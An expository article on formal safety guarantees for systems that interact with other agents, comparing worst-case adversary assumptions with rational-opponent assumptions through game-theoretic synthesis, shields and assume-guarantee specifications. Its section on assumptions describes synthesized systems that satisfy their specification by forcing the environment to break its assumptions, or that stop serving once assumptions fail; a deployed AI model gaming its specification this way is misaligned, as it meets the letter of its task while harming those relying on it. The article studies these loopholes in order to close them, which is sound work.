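# Worst-case adversaries or rational opponents: what safety guarantees for interacting AI systems should assume

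## Against whom does a safety guarantee have to hold?

A safety guarantee is a claim, backed by a proof or a similarly strong argument, that a system will satisfy some stated property. For a machine that works alone, such as a water pump controller, the claim concerns the machine and the physics around it. But many AI systems interact with other agents. A self-driving car shares the road with other drivers, a bidding program competes with other bidding programs, and a language model that handles someone's email reads messages from strangers. What happens to such a system depends partly on agents whose behaviour its designer does not choose, so any guarantee rests, explicitly or implicitly, on assumptions about what those agents might do.

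Computer scientists and game theorists make different assumptions about the other agents a system will face. Computer scientists who work on synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should achieve, traditionally assume a "hostile environment". Alonzo Church first posed the synthesis problem, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave it its modern form. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) remark in *Rational Synthesis* that assuming a hostile environment treats the other agents as conspirators whose only aim is to make the system fail. Game theorists suppose that the others have aims of their own, which may have nothing to do with harming anyone. Assuming hostility leads to guarantees that are hard to break but often hard to get. The game theorists' assumption makes more guarantees available, but each depends on having judged the other agents correctly.

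### Agents, strategies and plays

The system is the agent that the designer builds and wants the guarantee for. The other agents, or opponents, are all those whose behaviour the designer does not determine, including helpful ones. Formal verification research often treats all opponents as a single "environment".

The usual model is a game on a graph, with states for the possible situations and arrows for the moves between them. The agents either take turns or all choose at once, in which case their combined choices determine the next state. A play is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. Plays are infinite because a server or a traffic controller has no natural last step. A run that ends is modeled as repeating its final state forever.

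A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next move after every possible history. "Wait, unless the other car has stopped for me" is part of a strategy. The rule has to cover histories that may never occur, so we can ask how an agent would have reacted if something else had happened. If every agent has a strategy and chance plays no part, exactly one play results.

Two small games make this concrete. The first, CORRIDOR, adapts an example that Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015) used in *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*. A robot and one other agent share a graph of five states:

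- At Start the robot chooses. It goes to Junction, or it parks and stays parked forever.
- At Junction the other agent chooses. It waits, which leaves the robot at Junction for another round, or it gives way, which lets the robot into Passage.
- From Passage the robot goes to Goal, from Goal back to Passage, and so on without end. Nobody has any further choice.

The robot's goal is to visit Goal infinitely often. The other agent's goal is that the robot visits Passage infinitely often.

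The second game, CROSSING, adapts a game from *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025). Two vehicles, one of which is the system, approach an intersection. At every step, they simultaneously choose whether to move or wait. If both move, they collide, and the game stays in the crash state forever. If only one moves, it crosses, and the other keeps choosing with no risk of collision. Each vehicle prefers crossing to waiting forever, and waiting forever to colliding. A late crossing is worth as much as an early one.

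### Nothing bad happens, something good happens

A specification is the set of plays the designer accepts. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined two kinds of specification. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", such as two processes using the same resource at the same time. If a play violates a safety property, some finite history of that play already has no continuation that satisfies the property. A liveness property requires some "good thing", such as a program terminating or every request eventually getting an answer. For a liveness property, every finite history must have at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

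In CROSSING, "no collision ever happens" is a safety property and "the system's vehicle eventually crosses" is a liveness property. The robot's goal in CORRIDOR, where something good has to happen over and over, is also a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, "the car crosses, and hits nobody before then" combines the safety property that the car hits nobody before it crosses with the liveness property that it eventually crosses.

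The terminology is slightly unfortunate, because a "safety guarantee" in the ordinary sense usually has to state both what a system must not do and what it must do. A car that never leaves the garage would often satisfy a guarantee that contained only bans.

Safety and liveness clauses also fail differently once other agents are involved. An opponent breaks a safety property at an identifiable moment, but it breaks a liveness property by putting off some action forever. Even if the other agent in CORRIDOR has waited for a million rounds, it may still give way in the next one, so no finite log can prove that it never will.

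### The form of a guarantee

Write $\sigma$ for a strategy of the system, $\tau$ for a choice of strategies by all the other agents, $P$ for the specification, and $B$ for the set of behaviours by the others that the designer is prepared to face. A guarantee then has the form

$$\exists \sigma \;\; \forall \tau \in B : \;\; \text{play}(\sigma,\tau) \in P.$$

In words, the system has a strategy such that the resulting play satisfies the specification whatever the others do within $B$. If such a strategy exists, the specification is realizable under $B$; otherwise it is unrealizable. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment assumption as such a set of behaviours and requires only that it not be empty. If it were empty, every strategy would achieve every goal, and the guarantee would be worthless.

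The order of the two quantifiers matters because the system must choose one strategy that works against every opponent in $B$, without first learning which one it faces. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives an example in which two processes each set a bit at the same instant, and the second is supposed to make the bits equal. For each choice by the first process there is a matching choice for the second, but no single choice by the second matches both of the first's possible choices. If the second process can react to the first one's choice within the same step, copying it always works.

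If the system's strategy stays fixed and $B$ shrinks, the strategy still ensures everything it did before, because every behaviour in the smaller set was already in the larger one. It may also ensure more, because $B$ may no longer contain the behaviours that violated other properties. A smaller $B$ therefore makes a guarantee easier to prove but weaker, since it covers fewer opponents. Brenguier and colleagues call a fully antagonistic environment a "bold abstraction" of reality but still defend it as sound, because a strategy that wins against an adversary also wins against an opponent pursuing its own goals.

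A railway crossing example from Alur and colleagues' paper shows how a small change in $B$ can change the answer. A train may ask to enter a gate, and a controller may grant the request, deny it, or postpone the decision. If the controller may do anything, the train has no strategy that ensures it ever gets in. Two conditions on the controller could each be called fairness, but only the first gives the train a guarantee. If a controller that faces infinitely many requests must grant infinitely many of them, the train can get in by asking again after every refusal. If the controller only has to avoid leaving a request pending forever, it can promptly deny every request and keep the train out.

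### When the set contains everything

ATL, the logic that Alur and colleagues introduced, has an operator $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle$ for what a group of agents $A$ can bring about. The formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle \psi$ is true in a state if the members of $A$ have strategies such that every play consistent with those strategies satisfies $\psi$. The agents outside $A$ may behave in any way, so $B$ includes every possible behaviour and the guarantee is a worst-case one. The definition is given in terms of a game between two players, one who moves for all of $A$ and one who moves for everybody else. The guarantee therefore treats the agents outside $A$ as a single adversary, even though their interests may differ.

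Alur and colleagues contrast this with an older logic, CTL, which can express that something happens in every play or in at least one, but not what a particular group of agents can enforce against the rest. For a processor that needs access to a memory cell, the CTL formula engineers had used means only that all the processors together could always arrange the access, while the ATL formula means that this processor gets it no matter what the others do.

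In CROSSING, where $v$ is the system's vehicle, $\langle\langle v \rangle\rangle$(never crash) and $\langle\langle v \rangle\rangle$(eventually cross) might both be true because of different strategies. A designer therefore needs to check $\langle\langle v \rangle\rangle$(never crash and eventually cross), which requires a single strategy to achieve both. Plain ATL allows only one temporal condition after each strategic operator, so arbitrary combinations of conditions, and goals like "visit Goal infinitely often" in CORRIDOR, need a richer version called ATL*. The time to check an ATL formula grows in proportion to the size of the game, while checking ATL* can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

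A worst-case guarantee against "everything" covers all the moves that the model contains, and only those. Aminof and colleagues treat even a floor plan as an assumption about the environment, for instance that a robot leaving Room 1 can end up only in Room 1 or Room 4. CROSSING leaves out the rear-end collisions that happen at real junctions, so a guarantee proved in it does not cover them.

Requiring a guarantee to hold against everything the other agents might do can also be too strict. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (Zhang, Song and Chen, 2018) separates "no matter what the other agents do" from "no matter which strategies the other agents choose". The two agree when every agent sees the whole state and remembers the whole history, but they differ for agents such as autonomous cars with partial views and limited memory. The usual reading of the operator then limits the group $A$ to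 strategies that such cars could follow, while the cars outside $A$ may act as if they saw and remembered everything. A guarantee that passes this test also holds against the real cars, which are weaker opponents. Failing the test shows little, because the behaviour that defeats the system may be one that no real car could carry out. The paper therefore includes each agent's sight and memory in the model, and gives a four-state game in which a guarantee holds against an opponent with limited sight and memory but fails against an all-seeing one.

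### Smaller sets

Most proposals for shrinking $B$ appeal to what the other agents want or have agreed to. From the largest set to the smallest, the main choices are these:

| Behaviours in $B$ | Test for membership | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The rules of the game allow it | Which moves the others have |
| Undominated | The agent has no other strategy that is plainly better for it | The others' goals |
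| Equilibrium | No single agent gains by switching while the rest stay put | The others' goals, and that they anticipate one another correctly |
| Promised cooperative | The others have undertaken to behave this way | That they will keep their word |

The sets do not always nest. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better against everything the other agents might do, and weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better. No equilibrium contains a strictly dominated strategy, but some contain weakly dominated ones, so the order of the middle rows holds only for strict dominance. How much a promise permits depends on its wording, which can range from a mild condition like the gate controller's to naming one strategy for each agent, so that $B$ has a single member. Fisman and colleagues give the example of a protocol published by a standards body, where a programmer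 who implements it tends to assume that the programs at the other end implement it too. They want the published strategies to form an equilibrium, so that nobody has a reason to depart from them.

With equilibrium, what counts as a rational response depends on what the system does, so the set becomes $B(\sigma)$ and changes when the designer changes $\sigma$. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies rational verification, which asks whether a given strategy enforces a property against all rational responses to it. For some games and some notions of equilibrium, no rational response exists. The set is then empty and every property holds trivially, which is the problem that worried Aminof and colleagues. Brice therefore requires the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible.

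A rationality assumption can also restrict the group's own choice of $\sigma$. Li and colleagues extend ATL with an operator for what a group can ensure using only strategies that are not strictly dominated for its own members. Everyone else remains free to do anything, so $B$ stays at its largest. Anything a group can ensure in this sense it can also ensure in the ordinary sense, but the reverse may fail. A guarantee "for rational agents" can therefore be harder or easier to obtain than the ordinary one, depending on whether the paper restricts the group's strategies or its opponents' behavior.

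ATL cannot express the smaller sets in a formula, because it has no names for the others' strategies. Strategy logic can name them because it quantifies over strategies as ordinary logic quantifies over objects, and it can define a Nash equilibrium. Researchers have begun to use it in machine learning. *SLICR* (2026) uses strategy-logic specifications to train teams of learned agents against adversaries they can only partly observe. It reports improvements of up to 90% over methods that model the opponent, in tests that include a football simulator. Its theoretical guarantees hold only if the agents' learned internal summary preserves the relevant information about the opponent's strategy, which may be hard when the agents see only part of the game.

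The method also accepts only formulas with at most one switch between "there is" and "for all". The basic form of a guarantee, where $B$ is everything, has exactly one. A guarantee against rational responses, written out directly, has a second, because stating that $\tau$ is a best response to $\sigma$ means stating that no alternative $\tau'$ would serve the opponent better.

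## What does a worst-case guarantee give, and when is none available?

If $B$ contains every possible behaviour, the search for a guarantee becomes a zero-sum game between the system and its environment, a single player who moves for all the other agents. The system wins every play that satisfies the specification, and the environment wins every play that violates it. A worst-case guarantee is then a winning strategy for the system. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, calls winning strategies blueprints for controllers. A designer who finds one has both the program and the proof that it works.

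### Working backwards from failure

When the specification is a safety property and the players take turns, a short algorithm solves the game. Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, illustrate the idea with a variant of Nim. Eight balls lie in a heap. Two players take turns moving one or two of them into an urn, and whoever moves the last ball loses. The system goes first. A state consists of the number of balls in the urn and whose turn it is. The algorithm then runs as follows:

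1. Mark the bad states. Here there is one: eight balls in the urn with the opponent to move, which means that the system has just moved the last ball.
2. Look for states from which the opponent can force the play into a marked state, and mark those too. If it is the opponent's turn, one move into the marked set is enough. If it is the system's turn, all of its moves have to lead there.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
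4. If the initial state is still unmarked, the system can win. Its strategy is to move, at every turn, to any unmarked state.

With seven balls in the urn, the system can only move the last one, so step 2 marks that state. The opponent can reach it from five or six balls, so its turns at five and six are marked next. With four balls, the system can only leave the opponent five or six, so that turn is also lost, and the same reasoning marks the system's turn at one ball. The system therefore loses if it has to move with one, four or seven balls in the urn. It starts with none, which is unmarked, and wins by always leaving the opponent one, four or seven. To do this, it opens with one ball, then answers one with two and two with one.

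The strategy in step 4 works because an unmarked system state always has at least one unmarked successor (otherwise step 2 would have marked it), while an unmarked opponent state has only unmarked successors. The system can therefore keep the play in the unmarked region whatever the opponent does. If the algorithm took n rounds to mark a state, the opponent can force a failure from that state in at most n moves.

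Some tools run the same computation starting from the full set of safe states, which also gives a definite answer on whether the system can guarantee safety. *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs* (2013) gives the textbook version, which repeatedly deletes states from which the system cannot force the play to stay inside the remaining set and reports "unrealizable" if it deletes an initial state.

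The strategy needs no memory, since the right move depends only on the current state. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) notes that the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the graph. But Geeraerts and colleagues note that in many applications the graph is at least exponentially larger than the description a designer writes down, so even storing the strategy as a table of moves is unrealistic. For specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes plays with operators such as "always" and "eventually", the worst-case running time of synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

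Language models have recently made this search much more practical. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes a candidate circuit, and a conventional model checker either proves that the circuit meets the specification on every possible input sequence or returns a counterexample for the language model to use in its next attempt. The guarantee depends only on the checker, so the language model does not have to be trusted. On the 1,586 specifications of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 with up to two rounds of this feedback, while the best dedicated tool solved 1,297.

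### What the guarantee covers

A winning strategy works whether opponents are hostile, selfish, confused or badly programmed, so the designer does not need to know which they are. It also covers collusion, since the environment player can carry out a perfectly coordinated attack.

The guarantee also holds when the opponent's behaviour changes over time. An agent that cooperates for a thousand rounds and then turns against the system is following a single strategy throughout, and so is an agent that learns during the interaction. The guarantee holds even if the opponent has read the system's source code, because it covers every $\tau$, including those designed to defeat $\sigma$.

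Enforcing a worst-case guarantee can help a learning system as well as restrain it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields, components that block a learning agent's unsafe actions, in a grid world where an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept away from the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, which caught it more and more often as training went on. The paper attributes this difference to the shield handling avoidance, which leaves the agent free to learn the task. However, a small grid with known rules is close to an ideal case for computing a shield.

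A worst-case guarantee covers only the moves that the model allows the opponent. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, study a robot arm that builds an arch out of blocks while a person shares the workspace. In their model, the person can either put a block back where it came from or do nothing. A strategy that beats this modeled person guarantees nothing against someone who takes a block away or leans on the arm. The guarantee also depends on the timing of moves. In the same paper's grid world, two agents alternate single steps, so the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who can take two steps in a row, even if its intentions are ordinary.

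### CORRIDOR: the other agent can wait forever

The robot's objective in CORRIDOR, to visit Goal infinitely often, is a liveness property, so the safety algorithm does not apply to it directly. But keeping the robot away from Goal is a safety property for the other agent, so we can run the algorithm with the roles reversed.

The state to avoid is now Goal. Step 2 adds Passage, whose only exit leads to Goal. It does not add Junction, because it is the other agent's turn there and that agent can wait. It does not add Start either, because the robot's two options, Junction and parking, are both unmarked. The other agent can therefore keep the robot out of Goal forever from Start by waiting at Junction every time, so the robot's specification is unrealizable.

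*Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that in a turn-based game where one player tries to reach a set of states and the other tries to prevent it, exactly one of them has a winning strategy from each state. So if a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a particular strategy that defeats everything the system could do, and a designer can inspect that strategy. *Natural Synthesis* relies on this when it prompts a language model for either a circuit that meets the specification or a circuit that plays the environment and proves that no circuit can meet it.

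In CORRIDOR, the other agent also defeats its own goal by waiting forever, since that goal is for the robot to pass through Passage again and again. A worst-case analysis gives this strategy the same weight as any other.

### CROSSING: safe, or across, but not both for certain

In CROSSING the vehicles choose simultaneously, so a state is safe if the system has a single action that avoids disaster whatever the other vehicle does. Moving risks a collision as long as the other vehicle is still there, while waiting cannot cause one. Waiting until the other vehicle has crossed is therefore the only policy that guarantees no collision ever happens.

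The requirement "never collide and eventually cross" is unrealizable, because every deterministic strategy loses to some opponent. If the other vehicle keeps waiting, the system either moves at some step $k$ or never moves. If it moves at step $k$, it collides with an opponent who waits until then and moves at the same moment. If it never moves, it never crosses against an opponent who waits forever.

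Unlike in CORRIDOR, no single opponent beats every strategy. The system could drive straight past an opponent who always waits, and let an opponent who moves at step $k$ go first. If it knew which opponent it was facing, it would always win. Simultaneous moves can leave both sides without a winning strategy.

Randomness gets the system close to a guarantee. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the game "hide-or-run", in which a player behind a bush wants to get home and an opponent has a single snowball. The player loses by running when the opponent throws, but gets home by running when the opponent holds back or by hiding when the opponent throws. CROSSING is the same game, with waiting in place of hiding, driving in place of running, and the other vehicle's move in place of the throw.

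Suppose that the system moves with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and the other vehicle with probability $x$. The chance $p$ that the system gets across without a collision then satisfies

$$p = \varepsilon(1-x) + (1-\varepsilon)x + (1-\varepsilon)(1-x)\,p.$$

The first two terms are the cases where exactly one vehicle moves, and the last is the case where both wait and the situation repeats. Solving for $p$ gives

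$$p = 1 - \frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + x(1-\varepsilon)} \;\geq\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

Because the system behaves the same way at every step, no opponent can do better than the best one with a constant $x$, so only those opponents need checking. The system can therefore make the risk arbitrarily low but never zero, because if it ever moves with positive probability while the other vehicle is still there, an opponent who moves at that step causes a collision with positive probability.

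Against an opponent who never moves, a system that limits its collision risk to $\varepsilon$ waits $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, or a million steps for a one-in-a-million risk. The guarantee holds only if the opponent cannot see the system's coin flip before choosing.

### Safety by doing nothing

Both examples become easy if the designer asks only for safety, since the robot in CORRIDOR can park and the vehicle in CROSSING can sit at the line. The same is true of real safeguards. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proves that a shield permitting an AI agent only to halt always receives a safety certificate, as long as the starting state is not already unsafe. The paper calls that shield "safe and useless" and looks for one that forbids as little as possible. It prohibits one action at a time, choosing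 the prohibition that adds the most safety relative to the autonomy it removes. Counting prohibitions would be a misleading measure of lost autonomy, because very few are needed to confine the agent to its starting point.

In a robotics example from *Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024), a robot has to build an arch, and at the start "do nothing" is the only action guaranteed not to ruin the task. A robot that always does nothing keeps that guarantee but never builds the arch.

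Inaction isn't always safe. In the bouncing-ball example from *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a controller has to keep a ball in the air, and each hit adds a penalty. A controller trained only to minimize the penalty never hit the ball, and all 10,000 simulated runs failed. The Uppaal Coshy tool instead computes all the safe actions in every state, then trains a controller to minimize the penalty using only those actions. None of that controller's 10,000 runs failed, and it hit the ball little more than necessary.

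This works because the safety algorithm leaves unmarked every state from which safety is possible, rather than picking out one timid strategy. A shield built on the unmarked region therefore forbids only moves that would let the opponent force a failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that such a classical shield never blocks an agent that already satisfies the safety property. Any remaining overcaution comes from the size of $B$ or from the specification. The same paper calls classical shields overly conservative when the designer would accept a small probability of failure. If every useful action carries a tiny risk, a shield that requires certainty has to forbid them all.

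### No solution, or an expensive one

Brenguier and colleagues regard the antagonistic model as simple and sound, but identify two ways it can fall short. It may yield no strategy even though one exists once the other agents' goals are taken into account. It may also yield a strategy that works but is overcautious because it never takes advantage of those goals.

An unrealizable specification leaves the designer with nothing to deploy, whereas an overcautious system can still be deployed with its guarantee intact, and the waste may be tolerable.

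Muvvala and colleagues put both on one scale. For each state they compute an adversarial value, which is the cost of reaching the goal if the other agent does its worst, and a cooperative value, which is the cost if the other agent helps. Either is infinite if the system never gets there. CORRIDOR fits the scheme because a robot that reaches Goal once keeps returning to it:

| Region | Adversarial value | Cooperative value | States in CORRIDOR |
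|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Finite | Finite | Passage, Goal |
| Pending | Infinite | Finite | Start, Junction |
| Losing | Infinite | Infinite | Parked |

Inside the winning region, the gap between the two values shows how much the system might lose by being overcautious. Outside it, the verdict "unrealizable" covers both pending states, where the system could succeed with a cooperative opponent, and losing states, where it would fail even then. A robot that treats the two alike has no reason to keep going in a pending state.

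In one of the paper's grid worlds, an agent has to reach a goal cell without running into another agent, and each step uses one unit of energy. The agent needs 12 units to guarantee success whatever the other agent does, but only 5 if the other agent cooperates, though the layout was chosen to bring out this difference. No amount of energy can guarantee success for the arch-building arm, because the person can always undo what the robot has done.

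Overcaution can also affect where a robot works. In *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023), a robot arm that treats the human as an adversary uses extra energy to work beyond the human's reach. A strategy that instead minimizes regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight, stays near the human and gives them a chance to help. In *Let's Collaborate* (2022), computing a regret-minimizing strategy still requires an energy budget at least as large as the robot would need against a purely adversarial human.

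In *Natural Synthesis*, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 competition specifications at its first attempt, and 752 of them (54%) were unrealizable, meaning that no solution exists in the worst case. That share is a poor estimate of how often engineers meet such specifications in practice, because the collection is meant to test tools and many of its entries differ only in a parameter.

*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) compares programs that infer specifications from recorded behaviour. One program produced 51 LTL formulas, of which 12 were unrealizable. The synthesizer had treated each formula as something the system must enforce against an adversarial environment, so the system could not guarantee any clause that required the environment itself to do something. Other learners produced 121 formulas in a format that separates what the environment must do from what the system must do,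 and all of them were realizable. The comparison is imperfect because that format cannot express every pattern and the learners succeeded on different problems, but the 12 failures still had little to do with hostile opponents.

Some researchers think the adversarial assumption is wrong for many applications. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2018), in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, call it pessimistic and give the example of a server with many clients. Each client cares only about getting its own request granted, so none of them is trying to make the server fail. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, add that designers typically expect a system to work when the agents around it pursue their own objectives, not to work flawlessly under all conditions. They also argue that it is often easier to identify the overall goals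 of a human or a sophisticated robot than to model its behaviour in detail.

That last argument is a good reason to prefer goals to detailed behavioural models, but a weaker reason to give up worst-case analysis, which requires neither. The server example is a stronger reason, but it assumes that clients act as if they want their requests granted. A client that has been hijacked, or that has a bug and floods the server with requests, no longer acts that way, and only worst-case analysis covers it.

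A designer whose specification is unrealizable can also weaken it. No strategy in tic-tac-toe guarantees a win, but a player can guarantee a win or a draw, and Muvvala and Lahijanian test their method on both specifications. Weakening helps when the new specification is still worth having. In CROSSING, dropping the requirement to cross means the vehicle may wait at the line forever, and in CORRIDOR the only weaker specification left is one that allows the robot to park.

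## What happens when the other agents' good behaviour is written in as an assumption?

Instead of asking less of the system, a designer can ask something of the other agents. In synthesis, the usual way to do this is to write a single formula,

$$\text{Ass} \rightarrow \text{Gua},$$

in which the assumption Ass describes how the others are supposed to behave and the guarantee Gua describes what the system must achieve if they do. The synthesis algorithm then looks for a strategy that makes the whole implication true against every opponent. The game is still zero-sum, so the methods for finding worst-case guarantees still work.

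Both running examples become realizable under such an assumption. In CORRIDOR, if the other agent eventually gives way whenever the robot waits at Junction, the robot can go to Junction, wait, and then reach Goal. In CROSSING, if the other vehicle eventually moves, the system can wait for it to move and then drive across.

### Winning by breaking the assumption

An implication is also true when its assumption is false. Every play depends on the system's choices as well as the other agents', so the system may be able to make the assumption false itself.

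In CROSSING, a small change in the wording of the assumption lets an unsafe system satisfy the formula. Suppose the designer writes "the other vehicle eventually crosses" instead of "the other vehicle eventually moves". A system that drives out at the first step then satisfies the formula. If the other vehicle waits, the system gets across safely, as required. If the other vehicle moves, the two collide and the other vehicle never crosses, so the assumption is false, which makes the formula true.

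Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this with a coach who promises the team's owners a win provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Their formal example has an environment that sends requests ($r$) and a system that answers with grants ($g$):

$$(\mathsf{GF}\, r \,\wedge\, \mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg r \;\mathsf{W}\; g))) \;\rightarrow\; \mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\, g).$$

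Here $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ "eventually" and $\mathsf{X}$ "at the next step", while $\neg r \;\mathsf{W}\; g$ means "no request until a grant, or no request ever again". The environment is supposed to keep sending requests forever, but never to send another before the last one is granted. In return, the system must grant each request at the next step.

A system that never grants anything satisfies this formula by making the assumption fail. After the first request, the second clause of the assumption requires the environment to stay silent until a grant arrives. The environment can either stay silent forever, which violates the first clause because requests stop coming, or ask again, which violates the second.

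The trouble comes from describing the assumption as a set of plays. A guarantee that quantifies over a set $B$ of the others' strategies avoids this loophole, because the system cannot change which strategies are in $B$. In the request example, no environment strategy satisfies the assumption against a system that never grants, so the set of strategies that ensure it is empty. Aminof and colleagues rule out this case by requiring environment assumptions to be nonempty.

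Denying the environment every grant may be acceptable if it is an enemy. Bloem and colleagues object that a component's "environment" is often the rest of the product, which other engineers are building. A component that forces the rest of the product to misbehave ruins the product, even though it meets its specification.

### Four goals for a system that relies on others

The formula also leaves the system free to do anything once the others have broken the assumption, whoever was to blame. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, a synthesized controller may stop serving any of them, because the formula is satisfied whether it serves 100 planes or none. Nobody has to choose this behaviour deliberately, since a synthesis tool that minimizes circuit size will produce it if doing so saves a few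 gates.

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals:

- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantees as well as possible, in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up.** If no strategy can ensure the guarantees against every behaviour, still try to satisfy them when the environment makes it possible.
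- **Cooperate.** Where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil its assumptions.

Laziness is a failure to do what the system could still enforce. Giving up is a failure to try for something it can no longer enforce but might still get. The implication on its own secures only correctness. Bloem and colleagues rated existing methods against the four goals, and none met all of them. Part of their assessment looks like this:

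| Method | Correct | Not lazy | Never gives up | Cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stricter implication (GR(1)) | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Resilience to a few violations | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Robust synthesis | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computing a missing assumption | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Assuming rational agents | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

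The entry in the last row is "No" because rational synthesis proves its result for particular strategies of the other agents, not for every behaviour that satisfies an assumption.

### A stricter reading of the formula

Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a restricted form of LTL for which synthesis takes much less computation. A GR(1) specification lists assumptions and guarantees separately. Each list is divided into safety conditions, which must hold at every step, and liveness conditions, which must hold infinitely often.

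GR(1) synthesis also uses a stricter reading of the implication. The system has to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. It can no longer break a safety guarantee first and rely on the environment being forced to break an assumption later. This fixes the request example, because the system misses its first grant before the environment has broken any assumption. It also fixes the problem of the reckless vehicle in CROSSING, because the collision breaks a safety guarantee while the other vehicle has broken no safety assumption.

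The loophole reopens if the guarantee becomes a liveness condition, as when Bloem and colleagues change "grant at the next step" to "grant eventually". A system that never grants violates this guarantee, but not at any particular moment, so the stricter reading doesn't rule it out. The environment stops making requests, and the system wins again.

Loopholes of this kind still matter in robotics. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generate controllers that choose a robot's next action whenever the last one reports success or failure. To check whether a controller could win by making the assumptions fail, they give the system an impossible goal and remove its safety duties. The system can then win only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The test also identifies the assumptions responsible.

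Conner and colleagues also check each finished strategy for traps. When they specified retries in one way and combined this with a memory of unfinished actions, the synthesizer could return strategies that met the specification but entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. A different formulation, without that memory, gave working controllers in all six comparisons, under both ways of encoding the robot's actions. They therefore recommend auditing every strategy before deployment, even though the synthesizer has already proved it correct.

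A designer can also avoid the loophole by choosing assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the system does. Ordinary synthesis can check this with the roles swapped, by testing whether the environment has a strategy that ensures Ass. In the request example, it is enough to replace "requests keep coming" with "whenever no request is waiting for a grant, another eventually comes". The environment can always keep this assumption, even if the system never grants, so a system that never grants fails. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition on assumptions rather strong, so some useful assumptions will not meet it.

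### Tolerating a few violations

Closing the loophole does not stop a system from neglecting its guarantees after an accidental violation, such as one caused by a sensor error or a confused operator. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu propose $k$-resilience as one remedy. The system must keep its guarantees even if the environment breaks safety assumptions up to $k$ times, provided that a long enough period without violations follows for the system to recover. If tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, their method finds the best available trade-offs. But if the environment's behaviour goes beyond what $k$-resilience covers, the system is no more required to keep its guarantees than before.

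Robust synthesis aims to keep the damage from a violated assumption in proportion to the violation. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) starts with an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. The specification assumes that the clients never make requests at the same time, and requires the arbiter to grant each request at the next step and never grant both clients at once. One synthesized arbiter met this specification even though it entered a dead state the first time both clients made requests together and never granted another request.

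Their extended tool requires that if the environment commits only finitely many violations, the system does too. It marks every step at which either side breaks a safety condition, then solves a game in which the system may err infinitely often only if the environment does too. When two requests arrive at once, the resulting arbiter grants one, drops the other, and carries on normally. In simulation, the arbiters usually recovered from an environment error with at most one error of their own.

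For ten clients, adding this guarantee increased the circuit from 1,072 lines of code to 90,215 and the synthesis time from 0.81 seconds to 3,485. For fifteen clients, the circuit had about 6.2 million lines and took over seven hours to compute. The guarantee also puts no limit on how long recovery may take, and it no longer applies if an opponent keeps breaking the assumption forever, even if only once a day. It is designed for temporary faults and offers much less against a persistent attacker.

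Other versions measure how badly each side has broken its conditions and optimize the ratio between the two. For safety conditions, they can count the steps at which a violation occurs. They can't do this for liveness conditions, because no finite log can show a violation. Bloem and colleagues add that these methods optimize only for the worst case, so the system may still do less than it could when the environment behaves better.

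A different technique handles situations in which a worst-case environment could force a failure. The controller checks whether the environment is following a strategy that would force one. If it is, the controller calls a human operator some steps before a failure could occur. Otherwise, the system continues without raising an alarm.

### Which assumption should the designer write?

All these repairs start from an assumption that someone has already chosen. Brenguier (2016), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, studies how to choose the weakest one, meaning the one that permits the most plays. An assumption $A$ is sufficient for a specification $P$ if some strategy $\sigma$ produces only plays that satisfy $P$ or fall outside $A$:

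$$\text{Out}(\sigma) \cap A \subseteq P.$$

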